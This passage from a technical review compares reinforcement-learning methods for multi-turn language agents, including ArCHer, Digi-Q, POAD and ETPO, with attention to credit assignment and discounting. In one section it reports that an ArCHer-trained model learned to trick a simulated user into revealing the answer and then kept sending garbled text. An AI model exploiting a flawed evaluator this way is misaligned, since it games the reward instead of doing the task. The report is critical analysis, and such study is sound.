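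MultiWOZ is also a poor test of planning. The user's side of each test dialogue is already written, so a good question from the system cannot lead to a more helpful answer from the user. Jang and colleagues report that GPT-Critic also beat earlier systems on ConvLab, where simulated users respond to what the system writes.

### A larger critic for controlling phones

*Digi-Q* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) applied the same idea to agents that operate Android phones. The agent sees a screenshot and writes a command such as "click (0.8, 0.2)", where the numbers are a position on the screen. The whole command is one action. After each step, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro judges whether the agent has completed the task, and the reward is 1 if it has and 0 if it hasn't. All training uses stored attempts, many by agents that performed poorly.

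The critic is built on a vision-language model, which processes both images and text. Updating all of that model's weights with bootstrapped targets takes a lot of compute and is often unstable, so the researchers freeze the model and train only a small network on its internal features. However, these features may describe the screen well but contain little information about what a click would do. LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model, could answer questions about a screenshot but often failed to predict whether a click would open a new page.

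A critic with such features can ignore the action and give every command on the same screen the same score, which amounts to learning V instead of Q. Its predictions might look accurate on average, because some screens are closer to success than others, but it would be useless for ranking commands. In the bed conversation, an equivalent critic would score every reply at 0.6. To prevent this, Bai and colleagues first fine-tune the vision-language model on a yes-or-no classification task that makes it represent how actions change the screen. They then freeze the model and train the critic.

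The agent learns by sampling several commands for each stored screenshot and imitating the one with the highest Q. A critic that estimated only V could not be used this way, because it could evaluate a command only after the command had been tried. Digi-Q achieved a 21.2 per cent relative improvement over the best earlier method that learned from stored data, and in some cases it matched methods that train on live devices.

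Imitation learns only from the winning candidate. A policy-gradient update would also lower the probability of bad candidates, but Bai and colleagues argue that this can be unstable with stored data. In their experiments, imitating the best candidate worked about 20 per cent better than the policy-gradient update from ArCHer. Imitation suits phone screens because they usually have only a few sensible places to tap, so a handful of samples can cover most of them. A customer's question has many more sensible replies, so the same number of samples would cover a much smaller share of them.

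## ArCHer: an utterance-level critic that trains a token-level actor

Ranking and imitation both depend on having a good reply among a few candidates. A policy-gradient update needs only one reply at a time and an estimate of its advantage. Zhou and colleagues based ArCHer (Actor-Critic Framework with a Hierarchical Structure) on this update.

ArCHer nests a token-level decision process inside an utterance-level one. The utterance-level critic gives the token-level actor its reward at the end of each reply, so only the utterance level needs interaction with users. Because the critic can score replies that are never sent, the actor can train on as many extra replies as the developer has the compute to generate.

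### One round of training

Each round begins with new conversations between the actor and its users. The training program splits them into turns and adds the turns to a *replay buffer*, which also holds turns from earlier rounds. Each entry contains the conversation before the actor's reply (s), the reply (a), the reward (r) and the conversation after the user answers (s′).

The program then draws entries at random and trains two value estimates. The loss for Q is the squared distance from the usual bootstrapped target:

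L(Q) = (Q(s, a) − r − γV̄(s′))²

For V, the program keeps the stored conversation but drops the stored reply. The current actor writes a fresh reply b, and the loss is

L(V) = (V(s) − Q̄(s, b))²

Over many newly sampled replies, V approaches their average Q, which is the value of the state under the current policy. Neither formula takes a maximum, so the program never has to search through 10³⁰¹ possible replies.

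The bars in V̄ and Q̄ mark slow copies of the two estimates. Without them, every update to V would move the target for Q, and every update to Q would move the target for V. After each critic update, the program moves the copies part of the way towards the current weights:

copy ← (1 − τ) × copy + τ × current

This τ is a step size and has nothing to do with the τ in the expectile loss.

Finally, the program trains the actor. It takes another conversation from the buffer, has the actor write a reply b, and calculates the advantage A(s, b) = Q(s, b) − V(s). The loss is

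L(π) = −A(s, b) × Σᵢ log π(bᵢ | s, b₁ … bᵢ₋₁)

where bᵢ is the i-th token of the reply.

For most of their tasks, Zhou and colleagues list 128 new conversations per round, followed by 50 critic updates and three actor updates. Each critic update uses 256 buffer entries. If the actor writes one new reply for each entry, as the formula for V implies, it writes 12,800 replies per round that no user sees. By comparison, 128 conversations of at most 20 turns each contain no more than 2,560 replies. ArCHer therefore generates a lot of extra text in order to need fewer conversations, which makes sense when users cost more than computing time.

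An untrained critic would push the actor in random directions. ArCHer therefore freezes the actor for the first 10 or 20 rounds, depending on the task, while the critic learns.

The program also keeps two versions of each estimate, Q₁ and Q₂, and V₁ and V₂, to guard against overestimation. It calculates the advantage from the lower Q and the lower V. If Q₁ is 0.9 and Q₂ is 0.5 for an odd reply, the program uses 0.5. All four estimates share one language model and differ only in the small networks on top. Sharing the model saves memory but may weaken the protection, because an error in it can affect both versions in the same way.

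### Why old conversations remain useful

Suppose an earlier version of the shopping assistant asked "Which size?", received the answer "Double", recommended single beds and lost the sale. A Monte Carlo critic would lower its value estimate for the question.

ArCHer's buffer splits this conversation at the customer's answer. The entry for the question contains the request, the words "Which size?", a reward of 0 and the conversation up to "Double". Its target is V for the conversation up to "Double", and the program trains V on fresh replies from the current actor. As the actor gets better at recommending beds, V rises and so does the target for the question. The customer's recorded answer is still valid because a customer who reads "Which size?" answers the same way whichever version of the model wrote the question.

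V can also rise without any new conversations, because a better actor writes fresh replies with a higher Q.

This depends on Q being accurate for the fresh replies. Q learns only from replies that somebody sent, so its score for an unusual reply is an extrapolation. If Q overrates a strange reply when ArCHer runs online, the actor starts to send it, customers react badly, and the next round adds those reactions to the buffer, which can correct the score. ArCHer also avoids GPT-Critic's mismatched dialogues because it discards each fresh reply once the critic has scored it.

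In training, the current actor writes replies to conversations drawn from the buffer. Zhou and colleagues call this training on-policy, which is true of the replies, but the conversations may include situations that the current actor would no longer get into.

### Dividing credit inside a reply

The actor's loss multiplies every token's log-probability by the same advantage. Since the log-probabilities of the tokens add up to the log-probability of the whole reply, the loss is identical to

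L(π) = −A(s, b) × log π(b | s)

The basic version of ArCHer trains its actor with a plain utterance-level policy gradient. The actor generates tokens, but the method does not assign credit to them separately.

An optional third network does. It estimates the advantage that a reply will turn out to have, given the tokens written so far, and the program subtracts this estimate before it updates the next token. Zhou and colleagues call it a token-level baseline. They use a separate GPT-2 model and train it on the final advantage of each fresh reply, a Monte Carlo target without discounting:

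L(Ṽ) = Σᵢ (A(s, b) − Ṽ(s, b₁ … bᵢ₋₁))²

Each token's weight in the actor's loss then becomes A(s, b) − Ṽ(s, b₁ … bᵢ₋₁). In the bed example, the baseline is 0 before the first token and +0.2 after "Which".

| Token | Weight without the baseline | Weight with the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| "Which", before "size" | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| "size" | +0.3 | +0.1 |
| "Which", before "colour" | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| "colour" | +0.1 | −0.1 |

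Without the baseline, training makes "colour" more likely each time it appears, and only over many samples do the larger increases for "size" outweigh this. With the baseline, "colour" gets a negative weight straight away. The baseline makes the updates less noisy without changing their average. Longer replies benefit more, because they contain more tokens that had little to do with the result.

The baseline is a token-level value function whose horizon ends with the reply. It can still reflect a sale several turns later because it predicts a score from the utterance-level critic, which has a longer horizon.

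### A reward model that looks ahead

With γ at 0, the target for Q is just r, the immediate reward. The critic then predicts how well a reply scores on its own, as a reward model does in single-turn RLHF, and the actor's update is an ordinary single-turn policy gradient. (RLHF normally trains its reward model on comparisons between replies, whereas ArCHer would fit rewards it had observed.)

Any γ above 0 adds the value of what may follow. Zhou and colleagues illustrate the difference with a user who feels unmotivated at work. A single-turn assistant gives a list of tips, and the user complains about clichés. A multi-turn assistant asks whether anything happened, learns that a conference rejected the user's paper, and can then say something relevant.

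ArCHer's upper level contains only a critic. The language model makes every choice, one token at a time, and unlike CHAI's model it can run without the critic after training. The word "hierarchical" can therefore be misleading, because in many hierarchical methods an upper-level policy picks a goal and a lower-level policy carries it out. The survey *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025) calls ArCHer's upper level a "high-level module managing dialogue-turn granularity", which could also describe such a policy.

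### Learning from a fixed archive

The offline version of ArCHer trains only on stored conversations. Zhou and colleagues change both its critic and its actor to guard against replies that the critic overrates.

The critic uses implicit Q-learning (IQL), which trains V with the same expectile loss that ILQL uses, but over whole replies instead of tokens. The paper's formula for this loss subtracts Q from V instead of V from Q, which as written would favour the worse replies. This is presumably a slip, since the text describes a *higher* expectile. The formula also samples replies from the actor, although the appendix describes the critic's update as independent of the actor. Both points are worth checking against the code before reimplementing the method. The code is public in the *OfflineArcher* repository, along with the datasets and simulated players.

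The actor uses advantage-weighted regression (AWR), a form of imitation that gives better replies more weight:

L(π) = −exp(βA(s, a)) × Σᵢ log π(aᵢ | s, a₁ … aᵢ₋₁)

Here a is the stored reply. If the archive contains the three opening replies in their usual proportions and β is 4, listing beds immediately gets a weight of 0.45, "Which size?" gets 3.32 and "Which colour?" gets 1.49. A model that fits these weights perfectly would list beds immediately in 16 per cent of conversations, ask about size in 58 per cent and ask about colour in 26 per cent.

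AWR never uses a negative weight. It lowers a bad reply's probability only by imitating the alternatives more strongly, and it does not directly raise the probability of a reply that is missing from the archive. This makes it safer than a policy gradient, but a reply such as "Which size and colour?" would be hard to discover if it were not in the archive.

The offline version needs no separate imitation phase, because the actor's loss already includes imitation. It can also skip the frozen rounds at the start, because while the estimated advantages are close to 0, all the weights are close to 1 and the actor imitates the data.

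### Five tasks with a small model

The main experiments paired the small GPT-2 actor with a critic built on RoBERTa-base, a model that reads text but does not generate it. Every method started from an actor that imitated mediocre play. Zhou and colleagues chose five tasks:

- Detective Game is a text adventure about a murder. The player types commands such as "take paper" and scores points at milestones, up to 360. The shortest solution takes 51 steps, and the game stops after 60.
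- Twenty Questions has 157 possible objects. Each question costs one point, and a correct guess ends the game at no cost, so a player who never guesses the object scores −20.
- Twenty Questions Subset has only ten possible objects, but the starting model had learned from games with all 157.
- Guess My City has 100 possible cities and the same scoring. The player can ask any question, not just ones with a yes-or-no answer.
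- WebShop is a simulated online shop. The reward, between 0 and 1, depends on how closely the purchase matches the request.

A small language model, FLAN-T5-small, answered the questions in the guessing games. The experiments compared ArCHer with token-level PPO, filtered imitation trained on the best 10 per cent of recent games, and a version of CHAI that collected new conversations and ranked five candidates. The learning curves for the four games show the median of three training runs.

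ArCHer finished well ahead of the other trained methods on every task except Detective Game, where it matched the best of them. That game lists the available commands at each step, which probably makes good moves easier to find. Filtered imitation usually levelled off early. CHAI improved faster at first, before ArCHer's critic was ready, but its performance levelled off below ArCHer's.

On WebShop, the trained GPT-2 model also beat GPT-3.5, a much larger model that had only instructions and an example in its prompt. The result is less impressive because GPT-2 seems to have practised on the requests used to score it. The online version of the task had 100 shopping requests, and ArCHer's learning curve covers about 48,000 attempts, or about 480 per request. The GPT-3.5 scores come from the same range of requests. One of the two GPT-3.5 prompts had also worked much better with an older model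 that OpenAI had since withdrawn.

### How much the 100-fold figure shows

Zhou and colleagues report that ArCHer needs about 100 times fewer samples than earlier on-policy methods. The number comes from Twenty Questions, where PPO took more than 100,000 games to reach an average return just above −17, while ArCHer took fewer than 1,000.

A return of −17 is a low threshold. PPO started at about −17.5, so it needed to ask only about half a question fewer per game to reach −17. In the offline experiments, a model that simply imitated the recorded games scored −16.8. A higher threshold would make the ratio even larger, or impossible to calculate, because PPO never came close to ArCHer's later scores.

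The figure for ArCHer also conflicts with the paper's list of settings. For Twenty Questions, the list gives 128 games per round and 20 rounds with a frozen actor. That makes 2,560 games before the actor's first update, so the actor could not have improved within 1,000. With 2,560 games for ArCHer and 100,000 for PPO, the ratio would be about 39. For another experiment, however, Zhou and colleagues describe a buffer of 48 conversations as one and a half rounds, which implies 32 conversations per round. At that size, the frozen phase would end after 640 games, which is consistent with improvement within 1,000. The list may be wrong, but the paper does not make clear which round size was used for Twenty Questions.

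The larger problem is that the two methods differ in much more than the action unit.

| Setting in Twenty Questions | ArCHer | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| What the critic evaluates | Whole replies | Tokens |
| Data from earlier rounds | Reused, from a buffer with 10,000 entries | Discarded |
| New games per round | 128 as listed | 2,048 |
| How a late reward travels back | One reply at a time, through bootstrapping | Through GAE with λ = 0.95 |
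| Discount factor | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Actor's learning rate | 0.00003 | 0.000006 |

PPO trains on each batch several times before discarding it, but 100,000 games amount to only 49 batches. Zhou and colleagues found that it needed at least 1,024 new games per update to improve steadily, probably because its gradients were noisy. ArCHer can keep learning from a game many rounds later. This reuse alone could explain a large part of the gap, even if both critics used the same action unit.

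ArCHer and PPO used the same discount factor, 0.95, but it may have reduced the weight of later rewards more in PPO. ArCHer applies the factor once per reply, while token-level PPO normally applies it at every token. If the PPO program followed that convention and each question had ten tokens, a reward five questions away would keep 77 per cent of its weight in ArCHer and 8 per cent in PPO. PPO would then have assigned little value to a question that led to a reward only several questions later.

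The learning rates also differ, although the paper describes them as identical across methods. ArCHer's is five times higher in Twenty Questions and 50 times higher in the ten-object version. This can't be the whole explanation, because PPO had the higher rate in Guess My City and still gained less than half a point over about 15,000 games.

Testing the effect of the action unit would require training a token-level critic from the same replay buffer and leaving the rest of ArCHer unchanged. The online comparison includes no working token-level critic trained from replayed data. Zhou and colleagues' token-level DQN never achieved a non-zero score, and they did not include ILQL. CHAI reuses old data and evaluates whole replies, as ArCHer does, so its lower scores are evidence for training the actor but not for choosing utterance-level critics over token-level ones. Zhou and colleagues also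 give a theorem that favours utterance-level critics, but it concerns worst-case error, not the number of games needed. Their experiments support only the narrower claim that the complete ArCHer system needed far fewer conversations than one PPO set-up with a small model.

### Which parts of the method matter

The team also changed individual parts of ArCHer while keeping the utterance-level critic. In Guess My City, a buffer with only the latest 48 conversations made training unstable, probably because the critic overfitted to so little data. Buffers 10 and 100 times as large were both more stable and did not differ meaningfully from each other, so a moderate number of old conversations seems to be enough.

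Replacing the bootstrapped target with the final return, a Monte Carlo target, made learning faster at first because a reward no longer had to move back one reply at a time. Later in training, this version failed to improve reliably. Zhou and colleagues blame returns from outdated policies. They had already limited this problem by keeping only conversations from the three latest policies, but that also gave the Monte Carlo version a smaller buffer, which can itself cause instability. The experiment therefore does not show how much of the failure was due to the target.

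The token-level baseline produced a large improvement in Guess My City, where questions are longer and more varied than in the other tasks. The critic still scored whole replies, and the baseline only added an estimate for each partial reply. This is some of the paper's clearest evidence about action units, and it favours using both tokens and utterances. For short replies, the gain may not justify training another network.

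Using IQL's expectile loss online, with τ at 0.9, sped up learning in Detective Game but could make training unstable in the harder Twenty Questions. An expectile above the average makes V too high for the current policy, which distorts the advantages. Replacing the RoBERTa critic with GPT-2 made little difference after the early stages.

To test ArCHer at a larger scale, the team replaced the GPT-2 actor with Mistral 7B, which has about 70 times as many parameters. Mistral learned the ten-object game much faster than GPT-2, without first imitating recorded games. Some of this speed may come from the larger model's pretraining, which gives it more information about household objects. The result shows that the update works with a model of this size, but not whether ArCHer keeps its lead, because the team did not train Mistral with PPO or filtered imitation for comparison.

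### Offline results

The offline experiments used the full version of Twenty Questions. The scores for the ArCHer variants and filtered imitation come from 1,280 games across five random seeds.

| Critic | Training of the actor | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| IQL | AWR | −14.1 |
| Value of the next recorded reply | AWR | −14.5 |
| IQL | REINFORCE plus imitation | −15.3 |
| None | Imitation of the best games | −15.4 |
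| None | Imitation of all games | −16.8 |
| IQL | REINFORCE | −20.0 |

The online version of ArCHer updates the actor with REINFORCE. Offline, the same update reduced the return to the worst possible score, because the actor learned to favor replies that the critic overrated and played no new games that could have revealed the error. Adding imitation prevented this, but the actor then did only about as well as one trained to copy the best games.

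With AWR, the return rose to −14.1. Most of this gain came from the change to the actor, since replacing IQL with a simpler critic lowered the return by only 0.4. The simpler critic used the next reply in the recording for its target, so it learned the value of the original players' policy. Zhou and colleagues take the difference as evidence that the target should favour better replies. This is plausible, but the difference is only 0.4 of a question, and the table gives no margin of error.

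Both AWR versions beat filtered imitation, by 1.3 and 0.9 questions per game. This supports learning a value for each reply instead of copying whole successful games, which also contain bad questions. The team describes these experiments as preliminary. The table includes no token-level critic, so it doesn't show whether ILQL would have done better or worse on the same games.

### Repeated questions and garbled text

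Zhou and colleagues published sample games to check whether ArCHer had learned strategy or exploited flaws in the simulators. In the ten-object version, the model narrowed the possibilities from "man-made" to "furniture" and reached "chair" with its seventh question. They call this a near-optimal binary search, although four well-chosen yes-or-no questions can distinguish ten objects.

In a losing game with the full list, the model narrowed its guesses to wind instruments and ruled out the trumpet, trombone, flute and saxophone. It then asked "Is the object a clarinet?" nine times in a row and got the answer "No" each time. The model repeated itself like this more often in games it lost. An accurate critic should give a very low value to a question the player has already asked, so the repetition is probably a failure of the critic, the actor's update or both.

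Guess My City had a more serious problem, because the model easily learned to trick the simulated player into naming the city. The researchers blocked this by replacing any answer that contained the name with "I cannot answer that question." The trained model then learned to ask about the main language, which is a sensible opening, but some games still became incoherent. In one, the model ran several copies of "Is the city you are from London" together, and the simulator replied that its city was "from London". The model kept sending the same garbled text.

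A real person would have objected or left. ArCHer's value estimates can only be as realistic as the users who supplied the data, and a high score in Guess My City may partly reflect how well the model handles a faulty simulator. The actor's basic loss also has no term keeping its wording close to the original model's. RLHF systems usually include such a penalty, and it might have reduced the garbled text, though the paper does not test this. WebShop avoids the problem because its server accepts only commands in the correct format.

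### Use with larger models and real people

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that they ran most experiments on a small model to save computing time, and that a program calculated the reward in every task. ArCHer still needed thousands of conversations. Zhou and colleagues note that a system learning from live users might have only about 100, and suggest that a model which predicts users' responses could help it learn from so few. They also warn that optimizing for persuasion in commercial uses such as marketing may lead to unethical behaviour.

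*When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) adapts ArCHer to a 7-billion-parameter model that has to decide whether to clarify an ambiguous reference. At each turn, the actor writes both a question and an answer, and the critic picks the one with the higher Q. This brings back ranking, so the critic is still needed after training. The adaptation also adds a penalty for moving away from the original model. The first ten of its 28 rounds train only the critic.

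*When to Ask, When to Answer* also describes a weakness like the one that Bai and colleagues had to prevent in Digi-Q. A critic can predict the general level of the returns and still miss the difference between asking and answering. The paper's own method, BACE, therefore adds a loss term for that difference. If ArCHer's critic missed such differences, every reply would get an advantage of 0, and the actor would not learn which to choose.

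Training with a critic takes more memory and computing time. *A Survey on Multi-Turn Interaction Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that Gao and colleagues avoided this extra network in 2024 by training directly on preference comparisons, using a method they extended to multi-turn conversations. Whether a critic is worth the extra memory and computing time depends partly on how accurate its estimates are, and the size of the action unit affects both their bias and their noise.

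## Bias, variance and discounting at the two levels

*Bias* is the error in a training update that averaging over more samples does not remove, while *variance* measures how much updates differ from one sample to the next. Treating tokens rather than utterances as actions need not add bias. Under ideal conditions, both choices move the model in the same direction on average and differ only in variance.

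### Why the average update is the same

Let a₁ … a_L be the L tokens of a reply a, and let gᵢ be the gradient of the log-probability of token i, given everything before it. These gradients add up to the gradient of the whole reply's log-probability. The basic version of ArCHer multiplies each gᵢ by the reply's advantage A(s, a), which makes it an utterance-level policy gradient. A token-level method multiplies each gᵢ by that token's own advantage Aᵢ.

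Suppose the critic's values are exact, there is no discount inside the reply, and any reward arrives when the reply ends. Appending a token leads to only one possible next state, so a token's action value is simply the value of the longer text:

Aᵢ = V(s, a₁ … aᵢ) − V(s, a₁ … aᵢ₋₁)

After the last token, the value of the text is Q(s, a). In the sum of all L advantages, every value in between appears once with a plus and once with a minus, which leaves

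A₁ + A₂ + … + A_L = Q(s, a) − V(s) = A(s, a)

An utterance-level method therefore multiplies gᵢ by the advantages of all the tokens in the reply. On average, only Aᵢ makes a difference:

- The advantages of earlier tokens are already settled when the model chooses token i. They act as a constant, and a constant times gᵢ averages to zero because the probabilities of all possible tokens must still sum to 1.
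- The advantages of later tokens average to zero whichever token the model chooses at position i, because advantages in any state average to zero under the current policy.

What remains is the average of Aᵢgᵢ, the token-level update. The argument requires that the current model wrote the reply.

Token and utterance credit can have different totals even though the average update is the same. For "Which size?", utterance credit gives each word +0.3, a total of 0.6, while token credit gives +0.2 and +0.1, a total of 0.3. Preserving a total or an average also doesn't guarantee a correct update. In *How Much, Then Where*, Ma, Sun and colleagues (2026) multiply each reply's credit by non-negative token weights that always average 1. Weights of 0 for "Which" and 2 for "size" would satisfy this rule but give the model no push towards asking a question. They acknowledge that their rule preserves the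 average credit but not the direction of the gradient.

The proof also relies on summing over the tokens in each reply. Some training programs divide each reply's total by its length, so a token in a 100-token reply counts a tenth as much as a token in a 10-token reply. Ma and colleagues recommend this because longer replies otherwise contribute more to the loss. But the policy-gradient formula uses the plain sum, so dividing by length changes the average update at either level.

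### Noise in the second word

After "Which", the model chooses "size" or "colour" with equal probability. Let θ be the score that the network gives "size" relative to "colour". The derivative of the log-probability with respect to θ is 0.5 for "size" and −0.5 for "colour". Each sampled reply changes θ in proportion to the credit times the derivative for the chosen word.

| Second word | Rate | Update with utterance credit | Update with token credit |
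|---|---|---|---|
| "size" | +0.5 | 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 | 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 |
| "colour" | −0.5 | 0.1 × −0.5 = −0.05 | −0.1 × −0.5 = 0.05 |
| Average | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Both methods learn to prefer "size" equally fast on average. With utterance credit, though, each time the model asks about colour, the update makes "colour" more likely, because the credit includes the +0.2 from "Which", which is irrelevant to the choice between "size" and "colour". In a long reply, each token receives such irrelevant credit from all the others.

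Customers add noise too. Suppose nine in ten people who hear "Which size?" go on to buy a bed and one in ten leaves. If the observed outcome replaces Q, the reply gets 1 − 0.6 = +0.4 after a sale and 0 − 0.6 = −0.6 otherwise, and utterance credit applies that number to both words. With one-step token credit, "Which" gets 0.8 − 0.6 = +0.2 either way. Only the credit for "size" depends on what the customer does. It is +0.2 after a sale and −0.8 otherwise, which still averages +0.1. Ma and colleagues give the general rule that, with exact values, the one-step difference equals the advantage if the next state is predictable and equals it on average if not.

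Token credit is usually less noisy, but not always. Suppose the model now starts its reply with "Which" in two thirds of conversations and follows it with "size" nine times in ten. The value is 0.72 before the reply and 0.88 after "Which". The rates become +0.1 for "size" and −0.9 for "colour".

| Second word | How often after "Which" | Update with utterance credit | Update with token credit |
|---|---|---|---|
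| "size" | 90% | 0.18 × 0.1 = 0.018 | 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002 |
| "colour" | 10% | −0.02 × −0.9 = 0.018 | −0.18 × −0.9 = 0.162 |

Both columns average 0.018, but this time all the noise is in the token credit, so subtracting V is not always the best way to reduce noise. The best number to subtract for this word is 0.72, which happens to equal the value before the reply. The example is contrived, and a long reply is unlikely to produce such a match at many positions.

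Inaccurate token values are a more common problem. If the critic estimates 0.5 after "Which" instead of 0.8, then "Which" gets −0.1 and "size" gets +0.4. Training then discourages questions, although they lead to more sales than an immediate list. The two credits still sum to +0.3, so the total does not reveal the error. The update for the second word remains unbiased, because the error adds 0.3 to the credit of both "size" and "colour", and adding the same constant to every option does not change the average update. In general, a wrong value for a partial reply biases the update for its last token and adds only noise to the update for the next token.

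ArCHer's optional token-level baseline avoids this bias, and it greatly improved results in Guess My City. ArCHer subtracts the baseline's estimate from the final score of the whole reply. This leaves more noise than one-step token credit, but a bad estimate can't change the average gradient. The utterance-level critic can still misjudge the whole reply, and that error then affects every token in it.

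### Discounting per token and per turn

A discount factor below 1 applies once per decision, so its effect depends on the action unit. To get the same discount over a reply of L tokens, the token-level factor has to be

γ per token = (γ per turn)^(1/L)

With 64 tokens per reply, 0.95 per turn corresponds to about 0.9992 per token.

| Discount factor | Weight after one 64-token reply | Weight after five |
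|---|---|---|
| 0.95 per turn | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 0.9992 per token | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 0.95 per token | 0.04 | 0.00000007 |

A developer who copied 0.95 from an utterance-level program into a token-level one would make the model ignore almost everything after its current reply.

The conversion is exact for only one reply length. With a discount factor of 0.9992 per token, a 10-token reply keeps 99 per cent of the later reward and a 500-token reply keeps 67 per cent. Training therefore favours shorter replies when the later reward is positive and longer ones when it is negative. For example, the shopping assistant might have the option of asking "Which size and colour would you like?", which always leads to a sale but is five tokens longer than "Which size?". At 0.95 per token, the extra tokens multiply the longer question's value by 0.77, so training would favour the shorter one, even though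 it succeeds only 90 per cent of the time. A discount per turn favours fewer exchanges instead of fewer words.

Wen and colleagues, who criticized GLAM and TWOSOME for needing a restricted list of actions, work out the general effect by separating the discount between tokens (γ_w) from the discount between actions (γ_a). Once the policy has settled on one reply, the value after its first j tokens is

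V(s, a₁ … aⱼ) = γ_w^(L − j) × (r + γ_a V(s′))

With γ_w at 1, the first factor disappears. With γ_w at 0.95, the value after the first token of a 128-token program is 0.15 per cent of what it should be. Wen and colleagues compare this to assuming that later words in a sentence matter more than earlier ones, which is often false, as in "open the microwave", where the important word comes first.

### POAD: discounting only between replies

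Policy Optimization with Action Decomposition (POAD) is the method that Wen and colleagues developed to remove this mismatch. It keeps a critic that values every token, but its bootstrapped targets treat the end of a reply differently:

- Inside a reply, the target for V(s, a₁ … aⱼ) is V(s, a₁ … aⱼ₊₁), with no discount.
- After the last token, the target is r + γV(s′).

The discount now applies once per reply, whatever its length. Wen and colleagues prove that choosing the best token at each position gives the same result as choosing the best whole reply. In the bed example, the best reply that starts with "Which" is worth 0.9, and the only one that starts with "Here" is worth 0.4. The model should therefore write "Which" and then "size", and that reply is also the best of the three.

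POAD trains its actor with PPO and estimates advantages with GAE. Like the discount, the GAE parameter λ can shrink the learning signal that reaches early tokens. If the critic's values are exact, λ doesn't change the average advantage estimate, but a discount still changes the target the critic is trained to predict.

Wen and colleagues compared POAD with TWOSOME, which trains on whole commands, and with a token-level PPO that discounts at every token, which they call naive token-level policy optimization (NTPO). Two of the three test environments, a kitchen game and a simulated house, offer about ten commands at each step, and each command has 5 to 10 tokens. In the third, a language model writes up to 128 tokens of Python to train a classifier. Working code receives a score between 0 and 1 for how well the classifier separates the classes, and code that crashes receives −1. The models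 had about 7 billion parameters. The learning curves for the kitchen and house tasks average three training runs.

POAD learned faster than both alternatives and reached at least the same final level as TWOSOME. NTPO did worse than POAD, and the gap was consistently larger on the programming tasks, as expected with longer actions. Those tasks are the fairest test of the discount because POAD and NTPO used identical settings there. On the household tasks, the weight on a bonus for varied output was 100 times smaller for POAD than for NTPO. The comparison with TWOSOME is even less controlled, because POAD trained on each batch five times and TWOSOME only once. Wen and colleagues had searched for the best settings for each method, so this difference may reflect how many passes each can tolerate, but some of POAD's speed could come from the additional updates.

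A further test on Food Preparation, which involves heating a pancake in the simulated house, lowered NTPO's discount factor between tokens from 0.95 to 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 and kept the factor between actions at 0.95. The gap between NTPO and POAD widened as the token factor fell. In an eight-token command, the token factor applies seven times between the first token and the last, which leaves 70 per cent of the value at 0.95 and under 1 per cent at 0.5.

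Removing every discount would also solve the mismatch, and most language-model training does so. On Food Preparation, however, POAD and TWOSOME both did much worse with a discount factor of 1 between actions than with 0.95. The scoring may explain part of this difference. In a related test with other foods and appliances, Wen and colleagues gave higher returns to models that finished in fewer steps. If the main task was scored the same way, a model trained without a discount had no incentive to save steps but still lost points for taking extra ones.

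They also tested ArCHer, which came second to POAD on the harder of the two household tasks. It did poorly on Food Preparation, where removing the discount inside replies improved its score. Zhou and colleagues had already specified a discount factor of 1 for ArCHer's token-level baseline, so the version without this discount matches their description more closely.

A small case study shows how POAD divides credit inside an action. To heat a pancake, the agent has to open the microwave, put the pancake in and close the door. Wen and colleagues trained critics on 1,000 examples from a random policy and looked at the credit for "open the microwave" and "close the microwave". POAD's critic gave most of the credit to "open" or "close" and very little to "the microwave", as the formula for Aᵢ predicts, since the first word determines which command the agent will write. NTPO's credit for those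 first words was much further than POAD's from the credit TWOSOME gave the whole command.

These commands are easy to divide because the alternatives differ in a single word. The quality of a longer reply can depend on words that matter only in combination, and the critic then needs good estimates for many partial sentences. Wen and colleagues argue that choosing one token at a time makes the problem more manageable, but the critic still has to generalize across an enormous number of possible partial replies.

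Later work also uses separate discounts. In VETTA, Chen and colleagues use a discount factor of 0.95 per turn for the utterance-level values and no discount for the token-level values, even between replies.

### ETPO: token values with a penalty

*Entropy-Regularized Token-Level Policy Optimization for Language Agent Reinforcement* (Wen, Liao and colleagues, 2024), by several of the same researchers, uses the same discounting rule in another method, ETPO. ETPO learns Q for every token from stored interactions, and its targets also include a penalty at each token for moving away from the original model. These penalties add up to the penalty for the whole reply, so they are consistent between the two levels, as the values are. ETPO trains the model towards the adjusted probabilities, while ILQL makes its adjustments as the model writes.

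The test used 14 datasets and programming tasks like POAD's. The ETPO team recorded the best classifier each method found within 500 interactions. The comparison method, PPO-KL, used PPO but gave every token in a program the same credit and included a similar penalty in its reward.

| Model | Training | Average score of best classifier |
|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | None | 0.7965 |
| GPT-4 | None | 0.7973 |
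| CodeLlama-7B | PPO-KL | 0.8005 |
| CodeLlama-7B | ETPO | 0.8090 |

ETPO matched or beat PPO-KL on every dataset, but the average gain was small, and more than a third of it came from one dataset with 125 examples. ETPO also differs from PPO-KL in more than credit assignment, because it trains a Q-function on stored interactions.

On four of the datasets, the average quality of the programs during training improved faster at first with PPO-KL. The ETPO paper attributes this to shared credit, which reaches the start of a program immediately, whereas ETPO passes the signal back one token at a time. ETPO started more slowly but was steadier later and reached a higher level. These results are consistent with the noise in the bed example and with the delay from one-step backups over many tokens, although comparing only two methods can't separate those effects from the methods' other differences.

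### A theorem that favours utterance-level critics

Zhou and colleagues support ArCHer's design with a theorem about how accurately each kind of critic can estimate advantages. The theorem assumes one-step backups on the same stored conversations. It measures error as the average squared difference between the estimated and true advantage. Let γ be the discount per turn, L the maximum number of tokens in a reply, and ε a statistical error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√N for N recorded turns. Up to a constant factor, the bounds are

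token-level error ≤ B

utterance-level error ≤ B / (γ√L)

where B = (ε + √ε) / [(1 − γ)(1 − γ^(1/L))√L].

The token-level bound is therefore γ√L times larger. With γ = 0.95 and L = 64, that is 0.95 × 8 = 7.6. Since the error is squared, the typical error would differ by a factor of √7.6, or about 2.8.

Most of this factor comes from the longer chain of estimates. A discount of 0.95 per turn gives an effective horizon of 20 replies, and the matching discount per token gives about 1,250 tokens, or 62 times as many steps. Splitting the replies into tokens also gives the token-level critic 64 times as many training examples, which reduces its statistical error by a factor of 8 but offsets only part of the disadvantage.

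Two lemmas compare the conditions that the theorem needs. The first concerns *Bellman completeness*. Let F be the set of functions that the critic can represent. F is Bellman complete if, for every function f in F, it also contains the function that one exact backup would produce:

r(s, a) + γ E[f(s′, a′)]

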